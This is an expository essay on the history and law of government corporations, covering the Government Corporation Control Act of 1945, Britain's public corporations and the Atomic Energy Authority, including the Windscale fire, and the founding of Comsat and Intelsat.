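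The new structure did not save the RFC. In July 1953, under President Eisenhower, Congress ordered its liquidation, and its power to make new loans ended that September, according to the Reconstruction Finance Corporation's *Report to the Congress* (1954). The RFC still owned the rubber plants and a tin smelter in Texas, so Eisenhower's *Executive Order 10539* (1954) directed the Treasury to organize another corporation to take them over. The government abolished the RFC on June 30, 1957. Fannie Mae, which had begun as an RFC subsidiary, took over its mortgages.

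## The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945

By the end of the Second World War, the federal government had many corporations, including Jesse Jones's lending and factory corporations, but no general law governed them. In December 1945, Congress passed the Government Corporation Control Act, which put their budgets, audits, bank accounts and borrowing under outside supervision. The act also barred officials from setting up or acquiring a corporation to do the government's work unless Congress had specifically authorized it. The supervision has since weakened, but the requirement for congressional authorization is still in force.

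### A collection nobody had designed

Pritchett (1946), in *The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945*, cites a census of about 115 federal corporate agencies with more than $20 billion in assets. The number is a little misleading, because 60 of them were regional farm credit and home loan institutions, twelve each of five kinds.

Congress had only recently begun to study government corporations as a group. Senator Harry Byrd of Virginia, who led a joint committee on government waste, submitted a report on them in 1944 as part of the committee's series *Reduction of nonessential Federal expenditures*. GAO then compiled a guide of more than 500 pages, which Senator Alben Barkley presented as *Reference manual of Government corporations* (1945). The 1945 Act's list of wholly owned corporations, which has 41 entries, was still out of date when the Act passed. According to notes in the U.S.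 Code, six of the listed corporations had already dissolved and a seventh, the Farmers Home Corporation, had never opened.

Federal officials had created some of the corporations without any vote in Congress, using state incorporation laws that let almost anyone form a company by filing papers. The Commodity Credit Corporation, which lends to farmers, started in 1933 as a Delaware company under an executive order from Roosevelt. The Export-Import Bank started the next year under District of Columbia law. Congress might get a say only when such a corporation needed more money.

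Supervision of government corporations had lagged, and no audit requirement covered all of them until February 1945. The December Act went further, declaring a policy of bringing them all under "annual scrutiny by the Congress".

### Budgets, audits and borrowing

| Control | Section of the 1945 Act | Section of title 31 today | Who exercises it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | 102–104 | 9103–9104 | President and Congress |
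| Audit and annual report | 105–106, 202–203 | 9105–9106 | Inspectors general, outside auditors and GAO |
| Bank accounts | 302 | 9107 | Treasury |
| Borrowing from the public | 303 | 9108 | Treasury |
| Creating or acquiring a corporation | 304(a) | 9102 | Congress |

Each year a wholly owned corporation must send the president a "business-type budget" with its expected income, spending, borrowing and profit or loss. Under the U.S. Code, the president can change the budget before sending it to Congress. This gives the White House a regular chance to object to a corporation's plans, even if the charter protects the directors from dismissal.

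Congress has to consider a corporation's budget, but the corporation does not have to wait for Congress to approve it. The Act let corporations keep financing anything that existing law authorized and make commitments that lasted beyond one fiscal year. It did not change the rule on how the TVA could use its income.

Harold Seidman, who spent years in the federal budget office, called this a "qualitative rather than a quantitative review" of spending, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Legislators are supposed to judge whether a corporation's plans make sense, without fixing an amount for each item. That suits a business whose costs rise with its sales. A power company, for example, has to buy more fuel than planned in a cold winter. But this kind of review works only if legislators study the plans, which they seldom do.

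If a corporation abuses its financial freedom, the president can recommend that Congress treat it as an ordinary agency for budget purposes. Once Congress agrees, the corporation keeps its name and legal personality but follows the same fiscal rules as a department.

The Act's audit requirements were stricter in 1945 than they are now. GAO had to audit every listed wholly owned corporation each year, with access to all its books, files and property, and report to Congress by January 15. The report had to identify any spending that GAO thought unlawful. Corporations could not normally pay private auditors to examine their accounts. In 1975, at GAO's request, Congress reduced the requirement to one audit every three years. It restored annual audits in 1990 but assigned them to each corporation's inspector general or an outside auditor.

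The inspector general normally decides who does the audit. If a corporation has no inspector general, its head decides. This is worse than the original arrangement because it lets managers choose their own auditor. GAO can still review the audit or conduct its own, and congressional committees can ask it to.

The Treasury keeps the corporations' accounts unless the secretary allows a bank to do so or waives the rule. The secretary also sets the interest rate, maturity, price and timing of bonds that a corporation offers to the public. This keeps corporations from disrupting the government's own borrowing. A corporation that relies on borrowing therefore depends on a cabinet member whom the president can dismiss, unless its charter exempts it.

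Truman welcomed the Act in his signing statement (Truman Library, 1945), saying it would increase "orderly control by the Executive and the Congress" without making the corporations less useful. Congress wrote the Act to regain control of the corporations, but it gave the president and his appointees most of the powers that apply before money is spent.

### Truman's test

The Act set no criteria for when a program should be a corporation. Truman proposed a test in his 1948 budget message to fill this gap. He wrote that a suitable program is "at least potentially self-sustaining" and involves many "business-type transactions with the public". Such programs need more flexibility than annual appropriations usually allow, because their managers cannot know in advance how much business they will do.

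The Millennium Challenge Corporation, which Congress created in 2004 to give development grants to poor countries, meets none of the basic criteria for a government corporation. It sells nothing, has no prospect of covering its costs, and deals mainly with foreign governments. Congress nevertheless called it a government corporation and added it to the list in the Control Act, so it must submit a business-type budget. The Congressional Research Service points out that the U.S. Mint and the Patent and Trademark Office do meet the criteria, though neither is a corporation.

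The word "potentially" weakens the test, because almost any new venture could pay its own way if its backers' forecasts came true. Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support substitutes for imported oil, when many people expected oil prices to keep rising. Prices fell instead, and Congress abolished the corporation within six years. A badly run program can also pass the test. The TVA sold electricity and covered its costs throughout the 1970s, while it started reactors it would never finish.

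### Gaps in the Act

The Control Act lists corporations by name and does not define them, so a new corporation is not subject to its controls unless Congress adds it to the list or applies them in its charter. Congress can also remove a corporation from the list, as it did with Amtrak in 1997. The Congressional Research Service notes that exempting a corporation from general management laws, such as those on pay and freedom of information, has been politically easier than exempting an ordinary agency. Each exemption may be reasonable for the corporation that gets it, but together they have left a general law that covers only some of the bodies it was meant for.

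GAO (1983) found that 23 government corporations, about half of those then existing, were outside the accountability rules. It urged Congress to define "government corporation" and adopt general standards. Congress had still not adopted a definition by 1995, when GAO relied on corporations to identify themselves for its count. That count left out five others that people generally considered government corporations.

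The Bureau of the Budget, which had helped get the Act passed, set up a single staff to oversee how agencies formed and ran all government corporations. The staff shrank in the 1960s, and little of it was left by sometime in the 1970s. The bureau's successor, the Office of Management and Budget, has defended the change by saying that it reviews each corporation alongside other agencies that do similar work. This makes sense for budgets, since an official who knows the electricity industry will understand the TVA's plans better than a specialist in corporate charters would. But it leaves nobody responsible for comparing charters or checking whether a new one repeats an old mistake.

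The Congressional Research Service describes two schools of thought on how to govern these corporations. One would give each corporation as much autonomy as possible and put its duties in its own statute. The other would have a central office set criteria for new corporations and would have Congress pass a national incorporation law. The cases of the TVA's reactors and the RFC's loans support the second approach, though a central office under the president would also give him more influence over corporations that Congress wanted to keep independent.

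### Creating and acquiring corporations

The Act's rule on new corporations has lasted better than its audit requirements. In 1945 it barred any federal officer, agency or government corporation from creating or acquiring a corporation to act as an "agency or instrumentality of the United States", except under an act of Congress "specifically authorizing such action". The present text is shorter and refers only to agencies, but according to the official notes, the wording was changed for consistency. The notes give no indication that Congress meant to exempt individual officers.

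The act required wholly owned corporations chartered by a state, a territory or the District of Columbia to stop acting for the government by June 30, 1948, unless Congress reincorporated them. Congress gave the Export-Import Bank a federal charter in 1947 and the Commodity Credit Corporation one on June 29, 1948, a day before the deadline. Other corporations closed, including the Defense Homes Corporation, which had built housing for war workers.

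Later laws suggest that Congress reads the rule broadly. Congress has written exceptions for customs, immigration and tax investigators, who sometimes need front companies for undercover operations. A department that wanted to set up a genuine business would surely need statutory authority too.

In GAO's view, an agency also cannot avoid the rule by using a private intermediary. In 1997 the Federal Communications Commission had an association of telephone companies form two corporations to run subsidies for schools, libraries and rural health care. GAO concluded in 1998 that the commission lacked the authority to do this, and the two corporations merged into an existing company the next year. Section 9102 has no penalty of its own, so enforcement depends on GAO, Congress or a successful lawsuit.

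### Intel and the limits of the rule

The government's recent purchases of company shares look at first like the acquisitions that Congress restricted in 1945. In August 2025, the government agreed to take 433.3 million Intel shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion in grants that it had awarded but not yet paid, according to Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025). Describing the negotiation, Trump told reporters, "I said, 'I think you should pay us 10% of your company'" (Fortune, 2025).

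The Intel deal probably does not fall under section 9102. Buying a tenth of a company is not acquiring it in the ordinary sense, and Intel still makes chips for its own profit rather than acting as a federal agency. Tom's Hardware (2025) reports that the government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995) supports this reading. Michael Lebron sued Amtrak after it rejected his billboard display for being political. The Court held that a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes when the government creates it by special law to further governmental objectives and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. Intel meets none of these conditions. *Lebron* did not decide what counts as an acquisition under section 9102, but the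 Court cited the 1945 rule as evidence that corporations the government creates and controls belong to the government.

If section 9102 did apply, the Intel deal would be hard to defend. The CHIPS Act, the 2022 law behind most of the money, authorized grants, loans and loan guarantees but did not expressly mention shares. SoftwareSeni's *How the US Government Became Intel's 10 Percent Shareholder* reports that the Commerce Department relied on a broad reading of its "additional authorities". It is difficult to describe a broad reading of a general power as specific authorization. The lack of specific authorization would matter if the government bought most of a company's shares, chose its directors and used it to run a public program. A court would then have good reason to look at who controlled the company and what it was for, even if officials called the purchase an investment.

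A president can also gain influence over a company without owning any of it. When Trump approved Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, he obtained a "golden share", which PBS describes as a non-equity stake that gives the government substantial control over specific company decisions. American Action Forum's *AI* counts direct equity stakes in more than a dozen companies, which the administration obtained through the CHIPS Act, the Defense Production Act and the conversion of federal loans. The 1945 rule restricts who can create or take over a corporation for the government, but it does not stop a president from bargaining with private companies that want grants, loans or permission to merge.

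A president would find it much harder to found a new operating company alone. Only Congress can grant a federal charter, and section 9102 prevents his officials from using a state charter or buying an existing company for the purpose. He also cannot appropriate the money the company would need. A federal fund to hold shares in AI companies raises the same problem. Trump called for a sovereign wealth fund in a February 2025 executive order, but American Action Forum argues that Congress would have to establish it and decide which agency could receive the shares.

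A president could assign the work to an existing department that had the money and legal authority. The project would then have to follow the ordinary rules on hiring, purchasing and appropriations, and avoiding those rules is much of the reason for wanting a corporation.

Congress can still delegate the power to create corporations. The June 1940 act that let the RFC create them with Roosevelt's approval would have satisfied the 1945 act's rule, because it specifically authorized their creation. In another emergency, Congress could pass a similar law in a few days, and Senator Taft's objection to the RFC's subsidiaries would apply again.

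## British public corporations and the UK Atomic Energy Authority

Britain took a more uniform approach than the United States. While Congress was passing the Control Act in 1945, a new Labour government was preparing to nationalize coal, electricity, gas and the railways. It used the public corporation for all four industries. A minister appoints the board of this state-owned body and should then leave it alone. Herbert Morrison, a senior Labour politician, had developed the idea as minister of transport from 1929 to 1931. In 1954 a Conservative government adapted it for Britain's atomic program, which included nuclear weapons.

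### Morrison's board

In *Socialisation and Transport* (1933), Morrison defended a bill to put London's buses, trams and underground railways under one public board. The minister would choose its members for their competence, appoint them for fixed terms, and be able to remove them for "inability or misbehaviour". Members of Parliament and anyone with a financial interest in transport could not serve. After making the appointments, the minister would have only the few powers that the statute gave him. Complaints about fares would go to a tribunal.

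Morrison thought a government department would run such a business badly. The Treasury would hesitate to pay a transport manager much more than other officials earned. Steelmakers would get their local members of Parliament to demand cheap freight, and workers would press candidates for higher wages at every election. As a socialist, he also wanted ministers kept out of management so that they would have time to nationalize the next industry. But he was content to leave the Post Office as a department because its work was fairly routine.

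The Transport and General Workers' Union wanted a legal right to seats on the board. John Cliff, one of its officials, told the 1932 Trades Union Congress that labor had already been consulted and now wanted power. Morrison refused, arguing that if the unions got seats, the former shareholders, the big customers and London's 168 local authorities would demand them too, and each member would look after the people who had sent him. A union's director would also be in an awkward position during a pay dispute. Morrison instead offered workers training, consultative committees and full information about the business, and he kept their right to strike. Murphy (1933), a critic further to the left, complained that reformers were hailing the public corporation as "socialisation", much as they had once welcomed the Post Office.

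Morrison was probably right that a board of delegates would be hard to manage, but his alternative let one politician choose every member. The coalition government that took over his bill tried to avoid this by giving the appointments to five trustees, including the chairman of the London County Council and the president of the Law Society. Morrison called this a "pitiful device" because no minister would have to answer to Parliament for a bad appointment. That was a real drawback, though the trustees also made it harder for a minister to pack the board. After the war Labour gave the appointments back to ministers.

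The weakest part of Morrison's plan was its handling of informal talks between the minister and the chairman. He wrote that a minister must not be able to send for the chairman and tell him to change a policy. Yet he expected the chairman to have an "unofficial talk" with the minister before any delicate decision, to learn the minister's views, and he was confident that no self-respecting board would tolerate political interference. A chairman who needs the minister's approval to borrow, and wants another term, may find it hard to treat those views only as information. Morrison had seen the problem at the BBC, which was already a public corporation. He suspected that any political bias in its broadcasts came largely from interference by government politicians or from fear of them.

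### General directions and private pressure

The Coal Industry Nationalisation Act of 1946 put Morrison's division of labor into law. The minister of fuel and power appointed the National Coal Board, approved its large investment programs, and could give it "directions of a general character" on matters affecting the national interest. The board had to obey these directions and normally had to print them in its annual report. Its report and accounts went to Parliament. A minister who wanted to overrule the board would therefore have to do so openly and defend the decision. The acts for electricity, gas and transport used much the same formula.

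Ministers hardly ever used their power to give the boards general directions. In 1952 the fuel minister told Parliament that he had issued none to the coal, electricity or gas authorities, and implied that his predecessors had issued none either (Hansard, 1952). Ministers preferred to talk to the boards in private. *Political control of state owned utilities in the UK* (2019), a study by the economics consultancy Oxera, concludes that this let them intervene often without parliamentary scrutiny. It quotes the economists Vickers and Yarrow, who found that "general guidance was rarely offered but specific interventions were common".

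Ministers got most of their influence from money. Roy (1974), in *State holding companies*, lists investment, purchasing, prices and staffing as the usual subjects of informal control. In the mid-1960s Sir Richard Nugent, a Conservative, complained that ministers were interfering with gas prices. Fred Lee, the minister of power, replied that he had not needed to issue a direction, and that there was a procedure for boards that acted against their commercial interest "in response to the Government's views" (Hansard, *Nationalised Industries (General)*). Under that procedure, a board could ask for an easier financial target. Lee was in effect conceding that a minister's views could change what a board did without a formal order.

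Ministers also had influence through appointments. Chairmen served fixed terms, so those who hoped to stay had a reason to please the minister. Ministers could also dismiss people outright, though they seldom did. In November 1970, about a year after the Post Office became a public corporation, the minister responsible for it removed its first chairman, Lord Hall, and postal workers walked out in protest.

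In 1968 the House of Commons Select Committee on Nationalised Industries reported that ministers had reversed the intended arrangement by giving the boards too little guidance on policy and interfering too much in management. The committee proposed a single ministry to oversee the efficiency of all the industries. Other ministers could still ask a board to do something unprofitable for social reasons, but they would have to say so and pay for it. According to a member's question in Hansard (1969), the committee also recommended a statutory power over fuel prices, which would have replaced private requests with orders that Parliament could debate. The government rejected the new ministry in a ten-page white paper, *Ministerial control of the nationalised industries* (UK Government, 1969). In 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government also decided against a general power to give specific directions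 (Hansard, 1980).

The boards could resist ministers, however. A question in Hansard (1968) quotes the chairman of the Coal Board as saying that he was responsible to the whole nation and not to individual ministers, who came and went. Foster, in *Persuasion*, observes that on many of the most important subjects, persuasion worked very slowly and perhaps only where the parties already agreed. *More Light*, a 1959 Spectator article, made the opposite complaint to Nugent's, that the industries borrowed great sums "without any effective control whatever". All these complaints could be true, because a minister could delay a price increase that voters would notice but had neither the time nor the staff to work out whether a board's investments were sound.

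### Taking the atom out of the ministry

After the war the Ministry of Supply, which bought weapons for the armed forces, ran Britain's atomic research laboratory, plutonium factory and bomb design center. In April 1953 Winston Churchill set up a three-member committee under Lord Waverley to "devise a plan for transferring responsibility" to a body outside the government departments (Hansard, 1953). He did not ask the committee whether the transfer was a good idea.

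Lord Salisbury, the Lord President of the Council, took the resulting bill through the House of Lords. He argued that atomic energy was no longer just a way to make a bomb but was becoming one of the country's major industries by investment, and that it needed an industrial organization like those for coal and electricity (Hansard 1954). He also argued that a defense minister was the wrong person to decide between military and civil reactors, which were beginning to compete for scarce fissile material. In a December 1953 debate, also recorded in Hansard, he had told the Lords of similar arrangements abroad, with state companies for atomic work in Canada and Sweden and commissions in France and several other countries.

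A minister told the Commons that the project's "striking successes" were the reason for reorganizing it, according to Hansard's *Atomic Energy Authority Bill*. The government did not argue that the ministry had failed. George Strauss, who had been minister of supply under Labour, moved to annul the order that began the transfer, according to Hansard's *Atomic Energy (Ministerial Responsibility)*.

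The United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority took over Britain's atomic energy programme in August 1954. Its staff left the civil service, and it could negotiate their pay with the unions and manage its own contracts and buildings. But in other ways it was much closer to the government than the Coal Board was.

| | National Coal Board (1946) | Atomic Energy Authority (1954) |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the board | Minister of fuel and power | Lord President |
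| Directions | General only | General or particular |
| Money | Coal sales and loans | Mostly annual grants from Parliament |
| Main customers | Industry, power stations and households | The government, for bomb material and warheads |

Salisbury said the minister needed wider powers because atomic energy involved secrecy and foreign policy, and because the Authority depended completely on public money. He expected the Authority to earn very little for years, so it was a poor candidate for a corporation by Truman's test.

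Parliament tried to limit the minister's power with an unusual clause. He could give the Authority any directions he thought fit, but he was not to regard it as his duty to intervene in detail unless "overriding national interests" required it. Since he decided what those interests were, the clause did little to restrain him. It was more useful as an excuse for not answering questions about the Authority's daily business.

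The Authority's freedom over pay was also limited because the Lord President needed the Treasury's consent to set its annual grant, as a motion in Hansard (1954) provided. The Treasury could therefore still restrict what the Authority spent on staff. The Authority fell outside the remit of the Select Committee on Nationalised Industries, whose terms excluded bodies that got most of their money from Parliament (Hansard, *Nationalised Industries (Select Committee)*).

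The 1954 Act placed one strong external check on the Authority, which could not discharge radioactive waste without permission from the ministries responsible for housing and agriculture. But the Authority did not need outside permission to run a reactor.

### The Windscale fire

The plutonium factory was at Windscale, on the coast of northwest England. Its two reactors, called piles, had graphite cores, and fans blew air through them and up tall chimneys. Energy from the fuel's neutrons gradually built up in the graphite and could escape suddenly as heat. The operators therefore warmed a pile from time to time to release the energy in a controlled way.

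By 1957 the government was rushing to get a working hydrogen bomb before an international agreement could stop its tests, and the weapons program needed tritium and polonium as well as plutonium. The Authority loaded the piles with materials their designers had not planned for, trimmed the metal fins on the fuel cans to increase output, and lengthened the interval between energy releases. The government was the Authority's main customer as well as its source of money, so its orders for bomb material put enough pressure on the Authority that no minister had to direct it to make these changes.

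The operators began a release in Pile 1 on October 7, 1957. The next morning they judged from their instruments that it was dying out, so they heated the core again. But the instruments were not in the hottest places. On October 10 radioactivity was rising, and workers who opened an inspection hole saw fuel glowing red. They tried carbon dioxide, but it failed to cool the fire. On the morning of October 11 they pumped in water, despite the risk of an explosion, and then shut off the air. The fire was out by the next day. Filters on the chimney, which the physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on, caught much of the radioactive dust but not the iodine. The authorities banned milk from about 200 square miles of farmland for several weeks. Later estimates put the number of cancers caused by the fire at up to about 240.

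The Authority's chairman, Sir Edwin Plowden, appointed a four-member board of inquiry under Sir William Penney. Penney headed the Authority's weapons work, which used plutonium from the factory where the accident happened, and another member also worked for the Authority. Even so, the board's report, finished on October 26, was frank. The board blamed the second heating, which came too soon and too fast, but also criticized the instruments, the lack of a proper operating manual, and the unclear division of responsibilities.

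Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, had taken over ministerial responsibility for the Authority that January. He had just returned from Washington, where President Eisenhower had agreed to ask Congress to relax the ban on sharing nuclear weapons information with Britain. Macmillan feared that Penney's report would help the plan's opponents. He wrote in his diary that a company's board might expect to receive such a report, but that publishing it to the world was another matter. He withheld it and had the copies recalled. In November the government published a white paper that gave a milder account and put much of the blame on errors of judgment by the staff at Windscale. Congress changed the law in 1958, and the full report stayed secret until January 1988.

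The people who most needed the report were those living near reactors and the legislators about to write reactor safety rules, though Macmillan may have been right about Congress. The Authority's separate status did not help either group, because even when it investigated itself honestly, a minister could still withhold the findings from outsiders.

Macmillan also asked Sir Alexander Fleck, the chairman of the chemical company ICI, to examine the Authority's organization. Fleck's committee found that the group running the factories had too few senior staff for its workload, which suggests that freedom from civil service pay scales had not solved the recruitment problem. The Authority set up a central health and safety branch, as Fleck recommended, and never restarted either pile.

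In 1959 Parliament passed a law requiring nuclear sites to have a license, and an inspectorate began work the next year. The law exempted the Authority. One practical argument for the exemption was that the Authority employed most of the country's reactor experts, so the new inspectors would have known less than the people they were inspecting. But itmeant that the owner of the only British reactor to have had a serious fire, in 1957, did not need a license. The Windscale factory was licensed in 1971, when it passed to a new state company, British Nuclear Fuels. The sites that the Authority kept, such as Harwell and Dounreay, did not come under licensing until 1990. The TVA's power reactors, by contrast, had needed licenses from the start.

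### The reactor choice of 1965

The Authority also advised the government on which reactors to build. In 1965 the Central Electricity Generating Board, the public corporation that ran the power stations of England and Wales, had to choose a design for a new station, Dungeness B. The main contenders were an American boiling-water reactor and the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), which the Authority had spent years developing. The Authority helped the Board assess the bids.

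They chose the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), and in May Fred Lee told the Commons that Britain had "hit the jackpot". The board's published appraisal put the cost of the AGR's electricity at 0.457 old pence per kilowatt-hour, against 0.489 for the American design.

A difference of about 7 percent was far too small to justify such confidence. The only AGR in operation was the Authority's prototype at Windscale, which produced about 30 megawatts. Each of the two reactors at Dungeness B was to produce 600, or 20 times as much, and the winning bidder had not finished a detailed design. The company collapsed in 1969, and the station, due to open in 1970, first supplied electricity in 1983. No other country bought an AGR. Britain had ordered six more AGR stations by 1983, four of them by 1970, before it could learn anything from Dungeness B.

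The Authority's bias explains only part of this. The generating board, which had its own engineers and was going to pay for the station, agreed with the choice. The government also had reasons to prefer a British design, since it used the electricity industry's investment to support nuclear engineering companies, as Roy points out. The American estimates might have proved just as wrong, as the TVA's experience with its reactors later showed. Several AGRs eventually ran for more than 40 years.

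The Authority knew more about the AGR than anyone else in Britain, but it also had the most to lose if the board bought an American reactor. Its engineers had already solved many of the design's problems and could easily believe that they would solve the rest on schedule, so the Authority could give bad advice without being dishonest. The government could have asked engineers with no stake in either design to check the cost estimates, or ordered one station and waited. The inspectorate that Parliament had created in 1959 could judge the safety of Dungeness B but was not responsible for judging its cost.

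## Comsat, a private company chartered to carry out state policy

The British government owned the Atomic Energy Authority and paid for most of its work. In 1962 Congress tried a much looser arrangement for satellite communications, another technology with military roots. It authorized the creation of the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, which would be owned by telephone companies and members of the public and would help set up the worldwide satellite network that American foreign policy called for.

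### AT&T, the government or a new company

In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global satellite system, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The Soviet Union led the space race, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites. Kennedy's government also wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviets did, and it expected that AT&T, left to itself, would serve only rich countries.

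AT&T was the obvious company to build the system because it carried nearly all American international telephone calls and was developing its own satellite, Telstar. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed that the international carriers own the system jointly, which would have let AT&T dominate it. Critics objected that taxpayers had already paid for the rockets and much of the technology.

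Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee wanted a government corporation rather than a private company. Like the TVA in his home state, it would build the system and sell the service, renting channels to users. Levin (1965), in *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*, saw strong arguments for public ownership. The government already provided the roads and airways that private carriers used, and it had no undersea cables to protect from competition. Opponents feared that the government would soon intrude elsewhere in communications, and they expected a private company to attract engineers and capital faster.

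The evidence in this debate was poor. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Lee Loevinger* (1985), Loevinger, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, recalled telling Congress that satellites would carry about $10 billion of traffic a year within a few years. Somebody later found an extra zero in the calculation. Loevinger said he tried to correct the figure, but people went on using it.

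Forethought reports that the Defense Department preferred private ownership because it thought public ownership would need legislation and take longer. The State Department preferred public ownership, which would let it negotiate with foreign governments and look better abroad. The Justice Department also leaned toward public ownership because it worried about monopoly.

The Justice Department's position was pragmatic. Nicholas Katzenbach, the department lawyer who drafted the administration's bill, thought Kefauver's plan was "a good proposal" but had no chance of passing. He feared that the carriers' bill would win if Kennedy endorsed the plan. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Nicholas Katzenbach* (1985), he said this was why he suggested a new company that would sell shares to anyone who wanted them.

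Senator Robert Kerr of Oklahoma, who favored the carriers, questioned Katzenbach for a whole day at a hearing and then invited him to lunch. Kerr argued that carriers with no money in the company would take no interest in it and buy no capacity, and he suggested that they own half. This persuaded Katzenbach. AT&T still wanted the whole system, but by Katzenbach's account Kerr forced it to accept the compromise. Kerr was right that Comsat would need the carriers as customers, but they also owned the cables it would compete with.

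Kefauver and other liberal senators filibustered the bill. In August 1962 the Senate voted to cut off debate, which it had not done since 1927. Katzenbach believed that this vote made the Civil Rights Act of 1964 possible, because senators who had voted to end debate on a satellite bill could no longer refuse on principle to do so for other bills. To avoid a second filibuster, the House accepted the Senate's text unchanged, including some vague language that the negotiators had failed to settle, probably on whether Comsat could serve domestic customers.

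### Goals, shares and supervisors

Comsat was supposed to make a profit, but in the 1962 Act Congress also gave it goals that an ordinary company would not have chosen. It was to help set up a global system as quickly as practicable, pay attention to the needs of poorer countries and contribute to "world peace and understanding".

Congress reserved half the shares for FCC-approved carriers and barred any other shareholder from holding more than 10 percent. The president appointed three directors, the carriers elected six, and the other shareholders elected six. No carrier could vote for more than three directors, so AT&T could not fill all the carriers' seats by itself, however many shares it bought. Schrader (1965), in *The Communications Satellite Corporation*, pointed out that two large carriers could still fill all six together.

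Several parts of the government had powers over the company:

| Who | Main powers over Comsat |
|---|---|
| President | Approve its articles of incorporation, review its work and supervise its relations with foreign governments |
| State Department | Advise it on foreign negotiations and have the FCC begin proceedings to require service to a particular country |
| NASA | Sell it launches and advise on the system's design |
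| FCC | Regulate its rates, enforce competitive purchasing and equal access, and order or refuse additions to the system |
| Attorney General | Ask a court to stop it from acting against the Act's purposes |

The FCC began using its powers before Comsat had sold any shares. In the summer of 1963 it criticized the board for not yet offering shares to the public. When it approved a $600,000 bank loan that July, it restricted $500,000 of it to research and design, and the company complained that the FCC was taking over the directors' job. Schrader thought this kind of control might lead a court to treat Comsat as a public body, regardless of how the Act classified it.

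NASA controlled the rockets but had limited influence over Comsat. It could decide how much to help with the company's research, but once the FCC had approved a system, the Act required NASA to provide launches for it on request. Levin noted that the FCC could approve a design against NASA's advice. The launch contracts therefore served more to recover the government's costs than to direct the company.

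The Attorney General's power was unusual, because a private company can normally ignore national policy as long as it obeys the law. But a judge would have had trouble deciding whether a particular contract contributed to world peace.

### The president's three directors

Loevinger said that the directors appointed by the president were his idea, and that he suggested them to Katzenbach when the bill was close to deadlock in the Senate. Katzenbach wanted them to offset the carriers' conflict of interest, because the carriers would be Comsat's owners, customers and competitors.

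With all fifteen directors voting, a majority was eight. If the carriers' six directors opposed the other shareholders' six, either side could win with the votes of two of the president's three. If the twelve agreed, the president's directors could only object. Levin asked whether the FCC would give extra scrutiny to decisions that the president's directors opposed. The Act did not require this, and such a rule would have made the three seats much more powerful.

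The law also gave the president little control over the people he appointed. Kennedy (1962) told the founding board in his *Letter to the Incorporators of the Communications Satellite Corporation* that its members were not officers or employees of the United States. According to Schrader, the Attorney General concluded the same year that the presidential directors would also hold private offices, even though the president nominated them and the Senate confirmed them. Schrader also found some indication in the congressional debates that these directors would be fiduciaries of the company, legally bound to act in its interest. The Act set their terms at three years but did not mention removal.

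If the State Department had wanted Comsat to serve a poor country at a loss, a director appointed by the president who voted for this just to please him might have breached his duty to the company. He could have argued that the charter made such service one of Comsat's purposes, but any of the twelve directors the president had not appointed could have made the same argument. The State Department's better option was the FCC, which could order the service even if the board objected.

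Johnson's first choices for the board were Frederic Donner, the chairman of General Motors; George Meany, the country's top union official; and Clark Kerr, the president of the University of California. All three had eminent careers elsewhere, so they were unlikely to depend on the president or have much time for satellites. Under Gerald Ford, the White House (1975) announced Donner's reappointment until 1977. Presidents who wanted their own agents on the board would probably have replaced him sooner.

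Reflecting on his idea, Loevinger told the COMSAT History Project that preserving a particular interest through institutional arrangements was "an illusion". This is too sweeping, since the limits on voting stopped AT&T from electing all the carriers' directors, but it is a fair comment on the three presidential seats. Those seats also would not have made Comsat part of the government under the test that the U.S. Supreme Court applied to Amtrak in 1995, which requires the government to appoint a majority of the directors.

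### AT&T's stake and the choice of orbit

COMSAT (1978) dates the company's formation to February 1, 1963. In June 1964, the company raised $200 million by selling 10 million shares at $20 each, well below the legal maximum of $100, so that small investors could buy them. AT&T bought 29 percent of the company, and ITT, another communications company, bought 10.5 percent.

Levin thought AT&T's real power came from its traffic. AT&T was likely to be Comsat's biggest customer, but it could send calls through its own cables instead. Fewer calls by satellite would raise the cost of each one, which would drive away other customers. No limit on shares or votes could prevent this, though owning 29 percent of Comsat gave AT&T a reason not to ruin it. In December 1963 AT&T said it planned to meet its future transatlantic needs with satellites rather than more cables.

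Orbits were also in dispute. AT&T was committed to satellites at about 6,000 nautical miles, which move across the sky. Such a system needed 15 to 40 satellites to keep one always in view of both ground stations, and the stations needed expensive equipment. A satellite at 19,300 nautical miles circles the earth once a day and appears to stand still, so three could cover almost all the inhabited world. Levin cites estimates of $9.4 million for an average ground station in the low system and $1.3 million in the high one. The high orbit was therefore much better for poor countries and for smaller carriers that wanted their own stations.

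Comsat's first satellite, Early Bird, went into the high orbit in April 1965. AT&T had not imposed its preferred design, which is good evidence that it did not control Comsat. But the government directors may not deserve the credit. Hughes Aircraft had already shown that a high-orbit satellite could work, and Katzenbach recalled that its low cost surprised everybody, so a board interested only in profit might have made the same choice.

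Less than three years passed between the Act and Early Bird. Levin reports that none of the early forecasters expected a global system to cover its costs before 1970 or 1975. Comsat progressed quickly under private ownership, but it started with rockets and research that the government had paid for.

### Voting in Intelsat

Comsat could not build a global network alone, because other governments controlled the ground stations and telephone services at the far end of each link. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia formed Intelsat, an international organization to own the satellites. Members put in capital, paid to use the system and earned a return on their investment. They could own their ground stations and had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data.

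Comsat managed the system under a committee of the members, and as the American member it cast most of the committee's votes. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1 percent, enough to win an ordinary vote alone.

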